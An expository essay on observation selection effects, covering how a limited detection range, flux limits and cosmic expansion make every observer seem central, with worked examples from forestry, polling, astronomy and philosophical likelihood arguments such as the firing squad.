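# Observation selection effects: how a limited detection range makes an observer seem to be at the centre

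## What selection effects are and what it means to seem central

A person walking through a forest in thick fog sees the trees within perhaps thirty metres and none beyond. The visible trees form a rough circle, and the walker stands in the middle of it. A hundred metres further on, the walker sees different trees but is again in the middle of a rough circle. The fog cuts off the view at about the same distance on every side, so anyone standing well inside the forest would see a similar circle around them.

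This is a simple case of a selection effect, a distortion that arises because some things are more likely than others to enter the data. Here, the data include only the trees close enough for the walker to see. Anyone who maps the world from one spot with eyes or instruments of limited range has the same problem. It is worst for astronomers, who cannot travel a few thousand light years to observe from somewhere else.

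The detection range is the distance beyond which an observer detects few or no objects. Detection usually becomes less likely gradually as distance increases. In fog, a tree five metres away is almost certainly visible, a tree at twenty-five metres may or may not be, and a tree at fifty metres is almost certainly hidden. The detection function, written g(r), gives the probability that the observer detects an object at distance r. In an evenly planted forest, the trees that the walker counts thin out with distance as g(r) falls, equally in every direction. The walker's position is then an apparent centre, meaning the place from which objects seem to thin out, or move away, equally in all directions.

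### The net and the poll

The usual illustration of a selection effect is a fishing net. In *The Philosophy of Physical Science*, Eddington (1939) imagined a scientist who studies fish examining a catch and concluding that no sea creature is less than two inches long and that all sea creatures have gills. An onlooker objects that the sea holds plenty of smaller creatures, which slip through the mesh. The scientist replies that anything the net cannot catch is not a fish, and so is outside the science of fishes. Further hauls with the same net will keep fitting both rules, so they cannot show that the rule about length comes from the mesh.

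For the astrophysicist Eddington, the net stood for the human senses and intellect, and he thought that physicists could work out the fundamental laws of nature by studying them. The philosopher C. D. Broad, in his review *Sir Arthur Eddington's The Philosophy of Physical Science*, warned that readers might find this "a large order". The analogy also makes a more modest point, which doesn't depend on that claim. Broad noted that an ichthyologist who had measured the mesh could have predicted the minimum size of the fish caught before casting the net, and would have seen that the rule applies only to fish that the net can catch.

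The philosopher Nick Bostrom retells the story as a problem about evidence in *A Primer on the Anthropic Principle*, the opening chapter of his book *Anthropic Bias*. Someone catches a hundred fish in a pond, all longer than six inches. The catch is good evidence that few smaller fish remain if the net takes fish of every size equally well, but if the net cannot hold smaller fish, the catch is no evidence that the pond lacks them. So to judge what the catch is evidence for, one has to know which sizes of fish the net can hold.

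In practice, it can be hard to describe how a sample was selected, even afterwards. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest posted about ten million straw ballots for the presidential election and got back nearly 2.4 million. The Literary Digest's *Landon, 1,293,669; Roosevelt, 972,897* (1936) reported the returns "neither weighted, adjusted, nor interpreted". The returns gave the Republican challenger, Alf Landon, 57 per cent of the vote for the two main candidates. Franklin D. Roosevelt then won the election with 62.5 per cent, measured the same way.

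Most accounts attribute the error mainly to the mailing list, though Bostrom adds in a footnote that the bias from people who did not reply was just as important. The magazine took its addresses largely from telephone directories and car registrations, and in the Depression the poor, who favoured Roosevelt, often had neither a telephone nor a car. Lusinchi (2012), in *“President” Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, found this explanation inadequate. In May 1937 the pollster George Gallup's organisation had asked a sample of Americans how they had voted, whether they had received a Digest ballot and whether they had sent it back. Lusinchi reweighted the answers to match the known totals and estimated that the people on the mailing list favoured Roosevelt by 56.6 per cent. The list therefore understated Roosevelt's support by 5.9 points. The remaining 13.7 points of the error arose because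 nearly a third of Landon's supporters returned their ballots, against about a fifth of Roosevelt's.

These figures are less certain than their decimal places imply. In the Gallup sample, 64 per cent of those who had received a ballot claimed to have returned it, but only 24 per cent of recipients actually had, so the reweighting had to correct a large error. An earlier analysis of the same survey, by the political scientist Peverill Squire, ranked the two causes in the opposite order, with 11 points for the list and 7 for the missing replies. Squire and Lusinchi agree that the poll would have predicted the right winner if everybody on the list had answered.

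In 1932 the editors had noticed that too few Democrats in Massachusetts and Rhode Island were returning their ballots, and had correctly expected Roosevelt to win both states despite the poll's results. In 1936 they again thought their figures for the two states were too favourable to the Republican, Landon, but decided he would win both anyway.

A larger sample would not have helped, since more ballots sent and returned in the same way would have carried the same bias. Information about the filter might have helped. The magazine had also collected people's 1932 votes, and Lohr and Brick (2017) showed in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win* that weighting the returns by those votes would have given Roosevelt a majority in the electoral college, although the estimates would still have been badly off. Gallup, with a sample about a thousandth the size, named the winner and also predicted the Digest's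 mistaken figure to within one per cent, according to Bostrom. Predicting the Digest's figure is close to what Eddington recommended, which was to examine the net and say in advance what it will bring up.

### Limits of the instrument and the need for an observer

Bostrom (2007), in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine-tuning*, says a selection effect occurs when instruments sample only part of a domain, or when they sample all of it with uneven density. Fog does both, hiding all of the distant trees and some of those at middle distance.

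The net, the poll and the fog all bias data through the way it is collected. In the *Primer*, Bostrom distinguishes another source of bias, which is that someone has to exist to have the data. Intelligent life evolved on Earth, but this does not show that it evolves on most planets like Earth, because anyone who asks the question will live on a planet where it arose, however rare it is. The observation is equally likely whether intelligent life is common or rare, provided that it was going to arise somewhere. Questioning every intelligent species in the cosmos would not help, because each would report that life had evolved on its planet, and the planets without intelligent life would have nobody to ask.

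Bostrom reserves the term "observation selection effect" for biases of this sort. He proposes to handle them with the self-sampling assumption, a rule under which people reason as if they were a random observer from some suitable group. Other authors use the term for any filter on observation. *Observational Selection Effects with Ground-based Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Chen, Essick and colleagues, 2016) examines the two American LIGO detectors, which register ripples in spacetime from events such as the merging of black holes. The pair is most sensitive to sources above North America and the Indian Ocean. During the first observing run of the upgraded detectors, it was also 2.3 times more likely to be recording at local midnight than at noon, largely because staff did their adjustment work by day. So even if sources were spread evenly over the sky, detections would not be. This bias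 has nothing to do with where observers can exist. Like Eddington's net, the detectors miss some of what is there, and what they miss depends on direction and time of day.

A short detection range produces a selection effect that doesn't depend on the conditions for human life. An unattended camera on a pole in a foggy forest would photograph the same ring of trees that a person standing there would see.

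Some cases seem to fit either category. Francis Bacon told of a man who saw a picture in a temple of people who had made vows and escaped shipwreck, and who asked where the portraits were of those who had drowned after their vows. Although the drowned cannot report, Bostrom classes this as an ordinary selection effect rather than a bias from the need for a living observer, since anybody on shore could have noticed that the sailors were missing. His test is whether modelling the case requires a special theory of observers. Fog is also ordinary by that test, because the walker needs to know g(r) and can measure it by walking up to some trees.

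I think the shared name does some harm in the literature, because the remedies are so different. People who know how an instrument responds can often correct for it with routine statistics, but philosophers still disagree about how to correct for one's own existence.

### Three ways of seeming central

An observer can seem central in several senses, and a limited range of sight explains only some of them.

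The simplest way to seem central is to be in the middle of the region one sees. A walker in a foggy forest really is at the centre of the visible patch, and can tell this without counting trees, because the walker sees equally far in every direction. If the fog were thinner to the east, the walker would be towards the western side of the patch. The error comes only if someone mistakes the visible patch for the whole forest, or for a separate clump of trees with its own edge.

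The impression of being at the centre is stronger when the density seems to fall in all directions, because this concerns the objects themselves. Suppose the walker counts ten trees per hundred square metres close by, seven a little further out and two near the limit of sight. An even forest with a falling g(r) could produce these counts, but so could a real thicket centred on the walker, with no fog at all. A person in the main square of an old town, for example, sees the houses thin out towards the fields on every side because they really do thin out. To choose between the two explanations, the walker needs either an independent measurement of g(r) or a second set of counts from somewhere else.

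An observer with no limit on their sight can still see everything move away. If beads sit one metre apart on an elastic cord, and the cord stretches evenly until each gap is two metres, an ant on any bead finds that the nearest beads have receded by one metre and that beads which were three metres away have receded by three. More generally, suppose everything recedes from one point with velocity v = Hx, where x is the position measured from that point and H is the same for all objects at a given moment. An observer at position a who shares in the motion then sees an object at x recede with velocity Hx − Ha = H(x − a). This is the same law with the observer's position as the origin. Distant galaxies recede from the Milky Way in roughly this way, and astronomers in those galaxies would see the Milky Way and the rest recede from them.

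This appearance is not a selection effect, since nothing is missing from the data. It would also arise if there were a real centre. At a time t after an explosion, a freely flying fragment at distance x from the blast site has speed v = x/t. An observer on any fragment would see all the others recede by the same rule. To find the blast site, the observer would need other evidence, such as an edge to the cloud of debris.

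### Isotropy, homogeneity and the two principles

Cosmologists distinguish isotropy from homogeneity. Isotropy means looking the same in every direction from one place, as the view does to a sailor in mid-ocean on a calm, overcast day. Homogeneity means being the same, on average, at every place, like a well-mixed fruit cake in which every slice has about the same number of raisins.

Homogeneity and isotropy can each occur without the other. An orchard planted in long parallel rows is homogeneous, but the view along a row differs from the view across the rows. The view from the top of a perfectly conical hill is isotropic, but the hill is not homogeneous, since a few steps in any direction lead downhill. In a foggy forest, a walker can misjudge both properties. The view is isotropic whether or not the forest beyond the fog is, and because the walker counts fewer trees at greater distances,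 a homogeneous forest seems to thin out in every direction, as the hill slopes down from its top.

Isotropy seen from every place does imply homogeneity. For any two places, there is a point equally far from both, and if the view from that point is the same in all directions, the two places must be alike. But we have only the view from our own location, so to draw conclusions about the whole, astronomers add the Copernican principle, the assumption that our location is not privileged. This is like arriving in an unfamiliar city and assuming that the day's weather is typical, which is reasonable but sometimes wrong.

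The cosmological principle is the claim that the universe itself is homogeneous and isotropic on large scales. Sand on a beach differs from grain to grain, but one bucketful is much like the next. Similarly, galaxies gather in clusters, but these may average out over large enough volumes. If the universe looks isotropic from here and the Copernican principle holds, the cosmological principle follows by the argument about pairs of places. This conclusion depends on an accurate view, and a detection filter can make the universe look more or less uniform than it is. Fog makes surroundings look more alike by hiding whatever lies further off. The sensitivity pattern of the LIGO detectors would make an isotropic sky look patchy, so Chen and colleagues warned that anyone testing isotropy or homogeneity with gravitational waves must first understand which signals the detectors can pick up.

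### Nicholas of Cusa

The idea that every observer would seem central is about a century older than Copernicus's book. Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman and philosopher, set it out in 1440 in Book II of *De Docta Ignorantia* (*On Learned Ignorance*). In Jasper Hopkins's translation, it would always seem to each person, whether on the earth, the sun or another star, "that he was at the 'immovable' center" and that everything else was moving. Each person would fix the celestial poles in relation to himself, so the poles would differ for someone on the sun, the moon or Mars. Nicholas concluded that the world "will have its center everywhere and its circumference nowhere".

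His reason was that people notice motion only by comparison with something fixed. A man on a ship in midstream, he argued, could not tell that the ship was moving if he could not see the shore and did not know that the water was flowing. Limited sight plays a part here, since a view of the bank would correct the mistake. But Nicholas described the appearance of being at rest while other things move, which differs from seeing them thin out or recede.

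He also considered the fact that six constellations appear above the horizon, which seemed to favour a central earth. Nicholas replied that people on an earth displaced from the centre, along the axis through the celestial poles, would still see only half of the sphere of stars. This is exactly true only for people whose horizon contains that axis, but it is nearly true for others if the displacement is small compared with the sphere. His reply is an early example of asking what an observer away from the centre would see.

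Nicholas argued from metaphysics, without measurements, that the universe has no physical centre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cusanus, Nicolaus [Nicolas of Cusa]* (2009), he held that nothing in the created world is exact or utterly at rest, so nothing in it can be an exact, fixed centre, and only God is the centre of all things. The claim about how things would look to people on other stars does not depend on this theology. It also does not prove that the universe has no centre, because even if there were one, people scattered through the universe could each mistake their own position for it.

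## How a detection limit creates a centre and hides a slope

Let ρ be the true density of trees in the foggy forest. On average, the walker records a density of ρ·g(r) at distance r, where g(r) is the chance of detecting a tree at that distance. If ρ is the same everywhere, all the variation in this average comes from g(r). Fog makes g(r) fall with distance, so the recorded density is highest where the walker stands.

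Suppose the forest has four trees per hundred square metres, and the walker detects 88 per cent of the trees 25 metres away, 61 per cent of those at 50 metres and 14 per cent of those at 100 metres. The walker records about 4 trees per hundred square metres close by, 3.5 at 25 metres, 2.4 at 50 and 0.5 at 100. A second walker a kilometre away, in the same fog, records the same decline. Each finds that density is highest at their own position, although it is the same throughout the forest.

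Statisticians call the loss of points from a pattern thinning. Collins, Schliep and colleagues (2026) state the standard theorem about it in *Analyzing spatial point processes degraded by displacement and imperfect detection*. The theorem concerns a Poisson process, a random pattern in which points fall independently of each other with an average density that may vary from place to place. If an observer detects each point independently with probability p, the detected points also form a Poisson process, with p times the original density. So the walker's record has exactly the same statistics as a complete record from a forest that really does thin out, and the walker can't tell from the pattern alone that trees are missing.

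### A slope lost in the scatter

The same limit can hide a real trend. The arithmetic is simpler if the fog has a sharp edge instead of a gradual one, so that the walker sees every tree within R = 100 metres and none beyond. With one tree per 25 square metres, the visible circle holds about 1,257 trees.

If the walker maps these trees and the forest is even, their average position should be the walker's own, apart from chance. Trees spread evenly over a circle of radius R have a standard deviation of R/2 along any axis, which is 50 metres here. Averaging N independent positions divides this by √N, so the standard error of the average, which is the typical size of the chance displacement along each axis, is R/(2√N), or about 1.4 metres. The walker will therefore find that the centre of the trees is within a couple of paces of where they are standing.

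Now suppose the forest grows denser towards the east, so that at a distance x east of the walker the density is 1 + x/L times its value where the walker stands, with L = 5 kilometres. Five kilometres to the east the forest is twice as dense, and five kilometres to the west there are no trees. Within the visible circle, though, the density is only 2 per cent higher at the eastern edge than at the walker's position, and 2 per cent lower at the western edge.

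The slope moves the average position of the visible trees eastwards by R²/(4L), or half a metre. That is about a third of the standard error, so the walker cannot tell it from chance. Counting the trees on each side does not reveal the slope either. The walker should expect about 634 to the east and 623 to the west, a difference of 11, but chance alone typically produces a difference of about 35.

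Thinner fog would help because the shift grows with the square of R, while the standard error stays at 1.4 metres whatever the visibility. A wider view takes in more trees but also spreads them over a larger area, and the two effects on the standard error cancel exactly. At a visibility of about 240 metres the shift reaches 2.8 metres, or two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a result seriously. Even then the walker would have only an even chance of finding a displacement that large, because scatter is as likely to reduce the measured displacement as to increase it. At about 340 metres the shift is four standard errors, and the walker would rarely miss it.

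These figures assume that the trees are positioned independently of one another. Regular spacing, as in a plantation, would reduce the scatter and make the slope easier to find, and clumping would do the opposite.

Gradual fog can hide the slope's shape as well as its size. Suppose the detection function is the bell-shaped curve g(r) = exp(−r²/2σ²), which with σ = 50 metres gives the percentages quoted earlier, and the density of trees rises eastwards as exp(x/L), which near the walker is almost the same slope as before. Multiplying the two and completing the square gives another bell-shaped distribution of recorded trees, round and exactly as wide as the one in an even forest. Its centre lies σ²/L east of the walker, which is again half a metre. The recorded trees thin out equally on all sides of that point, even though the forest thickens steadily to the east.

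A walker who can move can detect the slope much more easily. One kilometre to the east, the density is 20 per cent higher, so the visible circle holds about 1,508 trees, 251 more than before, compared with a chance variation of about 53. But this comparison assumes that the fog is equally thick in both places. If visibility at the eastern site were about 91 metres instead of 100, the circle there would hold about 1,257 trees and the difference would vanish.

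### What one viewpoint leaves undetermined

That last difficulty would remain even if there were no scatter. Suppose the walker knows the recorded density m exactly at every point in view. Since m = ρ·g, any other detection function g′ would fit equally well if the true density were ρ′ = m/g′. An even forest in fog, a thicket in clear air, and any number of thickets that thin out more gradually in thinner fog would all give the same record. Counting for longer from the same spot improves the estimate of m but doesn't separate ρ from g.

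If g depends only on distance, trees at the same distance are equally easy to detect in every direction, so the ratio of the recorded densities 80 metres to the east and 80 metres to the west equals the ratio of the true densities. Differences between directions therefore remain in the recorded data, and the walker misses the slope only because they have recorded too few trees. However many trees they count, though, the walker cannot recover how the density, averaged over all directions, changes with distance from them, and that is the kind of change that would mark a real centre.

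Separating the two factors takes information from somewhere else. Surveyors can measure g(r) directly with objects whose positions they already know.

Observing from a second position also works, if g is the same function of distance there. Suppose walkers stand at points A and B, 50 metres apart, and each can detect every tree right beside them. The walker at A knows the true density around A. If the walker at B records only 61 per cent of that density around A, then g(50 m) is 0.61. The true density cancels out of the comparison, so the forest need not be even. If there were a real thicket centred on A and no fog, both walkers would map the same trees, and the walker at B would see them crowding towards A.

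Ecologists get a similar benefit from choosing their positions at random. In distance sampling, observers travel along straight lines and record how far each detected animal is from the line. Baer, Thomas and Buckland (2025), in *A foundation for the distance sampling methodology*, prove that the number of animals can be recovered from these distances under four conditions:

- each line gives some chance of detecting each animal;
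- every animal has the same known chance of falling within the surveyed strip;
- an animal in the strip is equally likely to be at any distance from the line;
- observers never miss an animal that is on the line itself.

Random placement of the lines supplies the second and third conditions. However clustered the animals are, randomly placed lines don't tend to run through the clusters, so any fall in detections with distance must come from the observers. For example, suppose observers record 100 animals within 50 metres of their lines, and close to the lines they record 4 per metre of distance. Since they miss nothing there, 4 per metre is the true rate, so the strips must hold 4 × 50 = 200 animals, and the observers missed half of them. Baer and colleagues also show that the result holds when some animals are harder to detect than others, which ecologists had conjectured since 1980. The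 result fails if observers can miss animals on the line, as they do when a whale dives beneath a survey ship.

It also fails when the placement is not random. Surveyors often work along roads, rivers or shorelines, and animals may avoid a road or gather at a river. *Data fusion of distance sampling and capture-recapture data* (2022) warns that if density depends on distance from the survey line, it becomes confounded with detection, and advises designing the survey to avoid this. Where that is impossible, *Accounting for animal density gradients using independent information in distance sampling surveys* (Marques, Buckland and colleagues) proposes collecting separate data on how density changes away from the road or shore and using them to correct the estimate.

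Astronomers are like a surveyor who can never leave one road. They can sometimes separate true density from detection by assuming a mathematical form for each. Collins and colleagues consider a case in which true density depends on measured conditions such as soil moisture, while detection is certain at zero distance and falls off with distance according to a known type of formula. If moisture does not vary systematically with distance from the observer, density and detection produce different patterns, and a statistician can estimate both.

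They extend the argument to densities with no fixed formula, treated as random draws from a broad family of smooth surfaces. But if the density can take any shape, a change in the density can compensate for any change in the assumed fog, as with ρ′ above. The two can then be separated only by prior assumptions about which surfaces are plausible. For example, a forest that happens to thin out smoothly around the observer is implausible only if we already assume that observers are unlikely to stand in such places.

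### Brightness limits and the preferred distance

In astronomy, much of the fog is simply faintness. Light from a source spreads over a sphere of area 4πd² at distance d, so a source of luminosity ℓ delivers a flux of ℓ/(4πd²), the energy reaching each square metre per second. A telescope detects the source only if this flux exceeds some limit. Doubling the distance means that a source must be four times as luminous to be detected. (Dust between the stars removes further light, an effect known as extinction.)

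For a population of sources with various luminosities, g(d) is the fraction luminous enough to detect at distance d. This fraction falls with distance, so the recorded density peaks at the observer, as in the forest. But a thin shell of space at distance d has a volume proportional to d², so if sources are spread evenly, the number detected in it is proportional to d²·g(d). This number is small near the observer because the shell contains few sources, and small far away because almost all the sources are too faint to detect. The survey therefore finds the most objects at a preferred distance in between.

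For example, suppose the average luminosity is ℓ₀ and the fraction of sources more luminous than ℓ is exp(−ℓ/ℓ₀). Let d₀ be the distance at which a source of average luminosity just reaches the detection limit. Then g(d) = exp(−d²/d₀²), and the preferred distance is exactly d₀.

| Distance, in units of d₀ | Share of sources detected | Detections in a thin shell (peak = 100) | Average luminosity of detected sources, in units of ℓ₀ |
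|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 16 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 78% | 53 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 37% | 100 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 11% | 64 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 2% | 20 | 5 |

About 71 per cent of detections lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times d₀. An astronomer who plotted them would find a thick shell centred on the Earth, with relatively few objects inside it. Astronomers anywhere else with the same telescope would find a shell centred on their own location.

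Real galaxies include a larger proportion of faint ones than this population does, so the preferred distance is shorter, at roughly half the distance at which a typical bright galaxy fades to the detection limit. For the New General Catalogue, which John Dreyer published in 1888, this is around 100 million light years, and structures near that distance, such as the Virgo Cluster, stand out. Fritz Zwicky's catalogue of the 1960s reached galaxies that appear about a quarter as bright, so its preferred distance is about twice as great, and the Pisces-Perseus supercluster, a more distant concentration of galaxies, becomes prominent. Both structures are real, but the brightness limit affects which of them an astronomer notices.

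Astronomers can test whether a shell is real by observing with a more sensitive telescope, because only a shell produced by a detection limit will move outwards.

### Why distant samples are brighter

The last column of the table shows a related distortion: the average luminosity of the detected sources increases with distance. At a quarter of d₀, the astronomer detects nearly every source, and their average luminosity is close to the true average. At twice d₀, the astronomer detects only sources more than four times as luminous as the true average, and their average luminosity is five times ℓ₀. The average for the whole sample is 2.5 times ℓ₀.

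Astronomers call this Malmquist bias, after Gunnar Malmquist, who analysed it in the 1920s. According to *Missing Information, Missing Data, and Selection Effects*, teaching notes from the astrophysics institute KIPAC, the bias occurs because a survey with a flux limit has an effective luminosity limit that rises with distance, so the luminosities it measures do not represent the whole population. The notes distinguish it from Eddington bias, which comes from measurement errors. Faint sources usually outnumber bright ones, so random errors move more sources above any given threshold than below it, and the survey overcounts bright sources.

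Malmquist bias creates another kind of apparent centre. To someone who overlooks the flux limit, sources seem to grow more luminous on average with distance from the Earth in every direction, so the Earth seems to sit where sources are least luminous.

One remedy is to discard data. In the example above, an astronomer could keep only sources more luminous than ℓ₀ and closer than d₀. Every such source is detectable, so within that region g = 1 and the recorded density is the true density of these luminous sources. A major drawback is that this leaves out the fainter sources nearby and everything further away. The method also requires reliable distances.

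The other approach is to model the missing sources, which is difficult because nobody knows how many there are. KIPAC's notes call this situation truncation, and distinguish it from censoring, where the observer knows that a source exists but lacks a measurement of it. Using a survey of galaxy clusters as an example, the notes show that an analyst can allow for an unknown number of undetected clusters, provided that there is decent prior information about the hidden population. An analyst studying the mass or brightness of clusters can ignore those outside the surveyed patch of sky, because they are missing for reasons unrelated to these properties, but must still account for clusters that were too faint to detect.

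### Expansion without an observable centre

The recession of the galaxies, like the stretching of the beaded cord, makes every observer seem central even if nothing is missing from the data. In *The Expanding Universe*, written in 1932, Eddington (1940) reported that only five of about 90 galaxies with measured velocities were approaching, and that all five were among the nearest. He wrote that the rest were receding "as though our system were a plague spot in the universe". He dismissed that impression by comparing the galaxies to the audience in a lecture room that doubles in size, where everyone would see everyone else move away.

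Bagla (2009), in *Hubble, Hubble's law and the expanding universe*, gives the three-dimensional version of the earlier one-dimensional subtraction. If a galaxy at position **r** has velocity **V** = H**r** as seen from the Milky Way, an observer in the galaxy at **r**₁ measures its velocity as **V** − **V**₁ = H(**r** − **r**₁), the same law with the same H.

For example, if H is 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is about 3.26 million light years), galaxy A, 10 megaparsecs from us, recedes at 700 kilometres per second. Galaxy B, 10 megaparsecs away at right angles to A, recedes at the same speed. From A, B is 14.1 megaparsecs away along the diagonal. Subtracting A's velocity from B's gives 990 kilometres per second along that diagonal, and 990 divided by 14.1 is again 70. An observer in A, B or the Milky Way could not tell from these velocities whether any of the three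 was the true centre.

Simply subtracting velocities is accurate only for speeds well below that of light, but the argument does not depend on it. If the expansion multiplies every distance between galaxies by the same factor in the same time, each distance grows at a rate proportional to itself. This is true for every pair of galaxies, so no galaxy has a special role.

For the expansion to look the same from every galaxy, speed must be proportional to distance. Lesgourgues (2004), in *An overview of Cosmology*, imagines galaxies A, B and C equally spaced along a line. If the expansion is the same everywhere, B sees C recede at the speed at which A sees B recede. A must then see C recede at twice that speed, and C is twice as far away. Continuing along the line gives speed proportional to distance. *Noether Symmetry in Newtonian Dynamics and Cosmology* (2020) derives the corresponding result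 in three dimensions: a velocity law that is the same for every observer moving with the expansion must be linear in position. The rate may differ between axes, so the universe could expand faster in some directions than in others and still have no centre.

Lesgourgues contrasts this with a law in which speed grows as the square of distance, where only an observer at the centre has a symmetrical view. If galaxies sit at positions −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line, their velocities are −1, 0, 1 and 4. The observer at 0 sees the neighbours on both sides recede at speed 1, but the observer at 1 sees one neighbour recede at speed 1 and the other at speed 3.

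Malmquist bias can make a linear law look quadratic. Astronomers often estimate distance by assuming that all galaxies of some type have the same luminosity. The remote ones they detect are unusually luminous, so they seem closer than they are. In the population tabulated above, a source at twice d₀ with the average luminosity for detected sources there would seem to be at only 0.89 d₀. Its velocity would be correct, so the rate of expansion would appear to be more than twice its true value. Nearby sources would give roughly the right rate, so speed would seem to increase faster than distance. In 1962 the astronomer Gerald Hawkins interpreted a diagram of galaxies, with distances estimated from brightness, as support for a quadratic law. Later astronomers attributed the curve to the brightness limit. If such a curve described real motion, the Earth would be at a unique centre, but astronomers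 in any other galaxy who made the same mistake would place themselves there.

Galaxies also have their own motions, caused by the gravity of their neighbours. Bagla puts these at about 300 kilometres per second, enough to cause errors of about 25 per cent in an expansion rate estimated from a single galaxy 10 megaparsecs away. The symmetry between observers therefore holds only on average, and it holds best at large distances.

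The proof also does not show where the galaxies end. In *Expansion of a spherical dust gas*, Müller and Weiss (2015) present an alternative to standard cosmology in which the universe is a finite ball of matter expanding into empty space, with the observer near the middle. They accept that the argument cannot hold exactly and everywhere in such a universe, but conjecture that it holds approximately throughout an inner region of nearly constant density, in which case their observer need not be at the exact centre.

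Whether an observer in such a ball can tell where its centre is depends on the detection range. For example, an observer might be 30 units from the centre of an evenly filled ball with a radius of 100 units, in which every galaxy recedes from the centre at a speed proportional to its distance. With a range of less than 70 units, the observer sees galaxies spread evenly and receding by the same law in every direction. With a longer range, the observer sees the galaxies run out on one side first and can infer that the centre lies in the opposite direction.

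## Thought experiments on what filtered evidence supports

A walker can draw the same map, centred on herself, in a uniform forest in fog or in a thicket in clear air. The map is more probable in the foggy forest, because every walker well inside it would draw a similar one, while only a walker who happened to stand near the middle of the thicket would. Philosophers have worked out how to weigh such coincidences, mostly using simpler thought experiments about fishing and executions.

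### Likelihoods and the fishing net

The likelihood of a hypothesis, written P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence E if the hypothesis H is true. Between two hypotheses, evidence favours the one with the higher likelihood, and the ratio of the likelihoods measures how strongly. If the evidence came through a filter, each likelihood has to be the probability of getting that evidence through the filter.

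Suppose an angler nets ten fish, all large, and wants to know whether every fish in the pond is large or half are small. If the net catches fish of every size equally well, the probability of catching ten large fish is 1 if every fish is large and (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, if half are small. The catch therefore favours the all-large pond by 1,024 to 1. If small fish always slip through the mesh, the net will contain only large fish either way, so both likelihoods are 1 and the catch favours neither hypothesis.

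A net may let only some of the small fish escape. If half escape, each fish landed from the mixed pond has a two-in-three chance of being large, and the probability of landing ten large fish in a row is about 1.7 per cent. The ratio is then about 58 to 1. Such a net weakens the evidence without destroying it, and an angler who knows what fraction of small fish escape can calculate by how much.

An angler's net can itself be evidence about what is in the pond. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, describes two anglers whose nets both have six-inch holes. One has an ordinary net, and her catch of large fish gives her little evidence about whether there are small ones. The other knows that somebody designed her net to catch every fish in the pond, so the large holes are strong evidence that the pond has no small fish. Neither angler could have caught a small fish, yet they should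 draw different conclusions. Thomas infers that a person's total evidence matters, and that whether they could have had different evidence is not important in itself.

Kotzen (2012) describes a similar case in *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments*. A research assistant who knows what is in the pond hands over a net with large holes if most of the fish are large, and one with small holes if most are small. The angler gets the net with large holes and catches a large fish. Given the net, the catch adds no evidence about the pond, but the assistant's choice of net shows that most of the fish are large.

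### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie invented the most disputed case. In the version that Rolston (1991) recounts, fifty sharpshooters fire at a condemned man and all miss. Should he conclude that they missed on purpose?

Kotzen compares the hypothesis that the squad missed on purpose with the hypothesis that it fired at random in the prisoner's general direction. Suppose each random shot has a one-in-ten chance of killing him. He would then survive fifty shots with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 194. If the squad missed on purpose, he was certain to survive. A bystander who sees him walk away therefore has evidence that favours a deliberate miss over random fire by about 194 to 1.

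The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that the prisoner himself can't reason this way. In Sober's view, anyone calculating a likelihood must take as given everything they know about the process of observation, as the angler does with the mesh. The prisoner knows that he is alive to make the observation. Given that, he is certain to find himself alive, whatever the squad intended. Both likelihoods are therefore 1, as they were with the large-holed net, and his survival favours neither hypothesis. Sober allowed that the prisoner may have other information that helps him interpret his survival, but he would not get it by comparing these likelihoods.

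Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that this takes too much as given. As Kotzen describes Weisberg's position, the prisoner may assume only conditional facts about what he could not have observed, such as that if the shots had killed him, he would not have noticed. That is true whether or not the squad meant to miss, and it leaves open whether he survives. The likelihoods therefore remain 1 and 1 in 194, and the prisoner agrees with the bystander.

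Kotzen thinks the dispute over how much to assume is misguided, because it arises from assuming facts about how the observation was made at all. The angler's observation ended with a large fish in the net, and that is also a fact about the process. If the angler must assume it too, a large fish was certain under every hypothesis, and no catch could ever be evidence for anything. Sober therefore needs a principled reason to assume some facts about the process and leave out others. Sober's rule also awkwardly implies that the prisoner and the bystander should draw different conclusions from watching the same event.

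Kotzen's alternative is to treat information about the process, I, as "just another piece of evidence". Instead of comparing P(E | H and I) under each hypothesis, he compares

P(E and I | H) = P(E | H and I) × P(I | H).

The first factor on the right is Sober's likelihood. The second is the probability that the observation would have taken place in that way. For the prisoner, the first factor is 1 under both hypotheses, but the second is 1 if the squad meant to miss and 1 in 194 if it fired at random, so the ratio is again 194 to 1. For the ordinary net, the mesh doesn't depend on the fish, so the second factor is the same for both ponds and Kotzen's rule gives the same result as Sober's. For the research assistant's net, the ratio depends only on the second factor.

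Sober, Weisberg and Kotzen can agree on all the facts of the execution but disagree about what to condition on, or take as given, when calculating the likelihoods. Sober conditions on the prisoner being alive, while Weisberg conditions only on the prisoner's inability to observe his own death. Kotzen counts the prisoner being alive as part of the evidence.

Sober could answer that the real evidence is that the prisoner is alive, and that his observing it adds nothing. Kotzen agrees that it adds nothing, but says that what matters is how confident the prisoner should be once he knows both that he is alive and that he has observed it. Jantzen (2014) also argues, in *Piecewise Versus Total Support*, that the trouble comes from confusing two questions about support, and that separating them removes the ambiguity. On that reading, Sober is right about what the observation adds to the fact of being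 alive, and Kotzen is right about what the prisoner should believe overall.

Kotzen has the better case about the prisoner's overall belief, meaning what he would bet on. Before the volley, the prisoner and the bystander can agree that if the prisoner survives, the squad probably meant to miss. It would be odd if, once he survived, he alone had to abandon that conclusion. The philosopher Alexander Pruss has proved a theorem that supports this. Under some technical assumptions, people maximise the expected accuracy of their beliefs if they simply update on what they learn whenever they can, even if they would have ceased to exist in other outcomes.

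The argument from prior agreement is weaker when the person could not have formed a view earlier. Kotzen tries to extend the verdict to such a case with a story in which doctors either carefully stored the fertilised egg he grew from or threw it around the laboratory. He finds it intuitive that his existence now is evidence of careful storage. He then applies his rule to the fine-tuning argument, which infers a designer from the fact that the constants of physics permit life. He concludes that this argument may fail, but not merely because nobody could have observed a lifeless universe.

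*Existential Bias* recommends treating one's own existence as something that might not have happened, and accepts that doing so shifts belief massively towards the existence of many universes. Readers who find that result absurd may want to accept the reasoning in the firing squad case without extending it to their own existence.

### A history that only survivors can read

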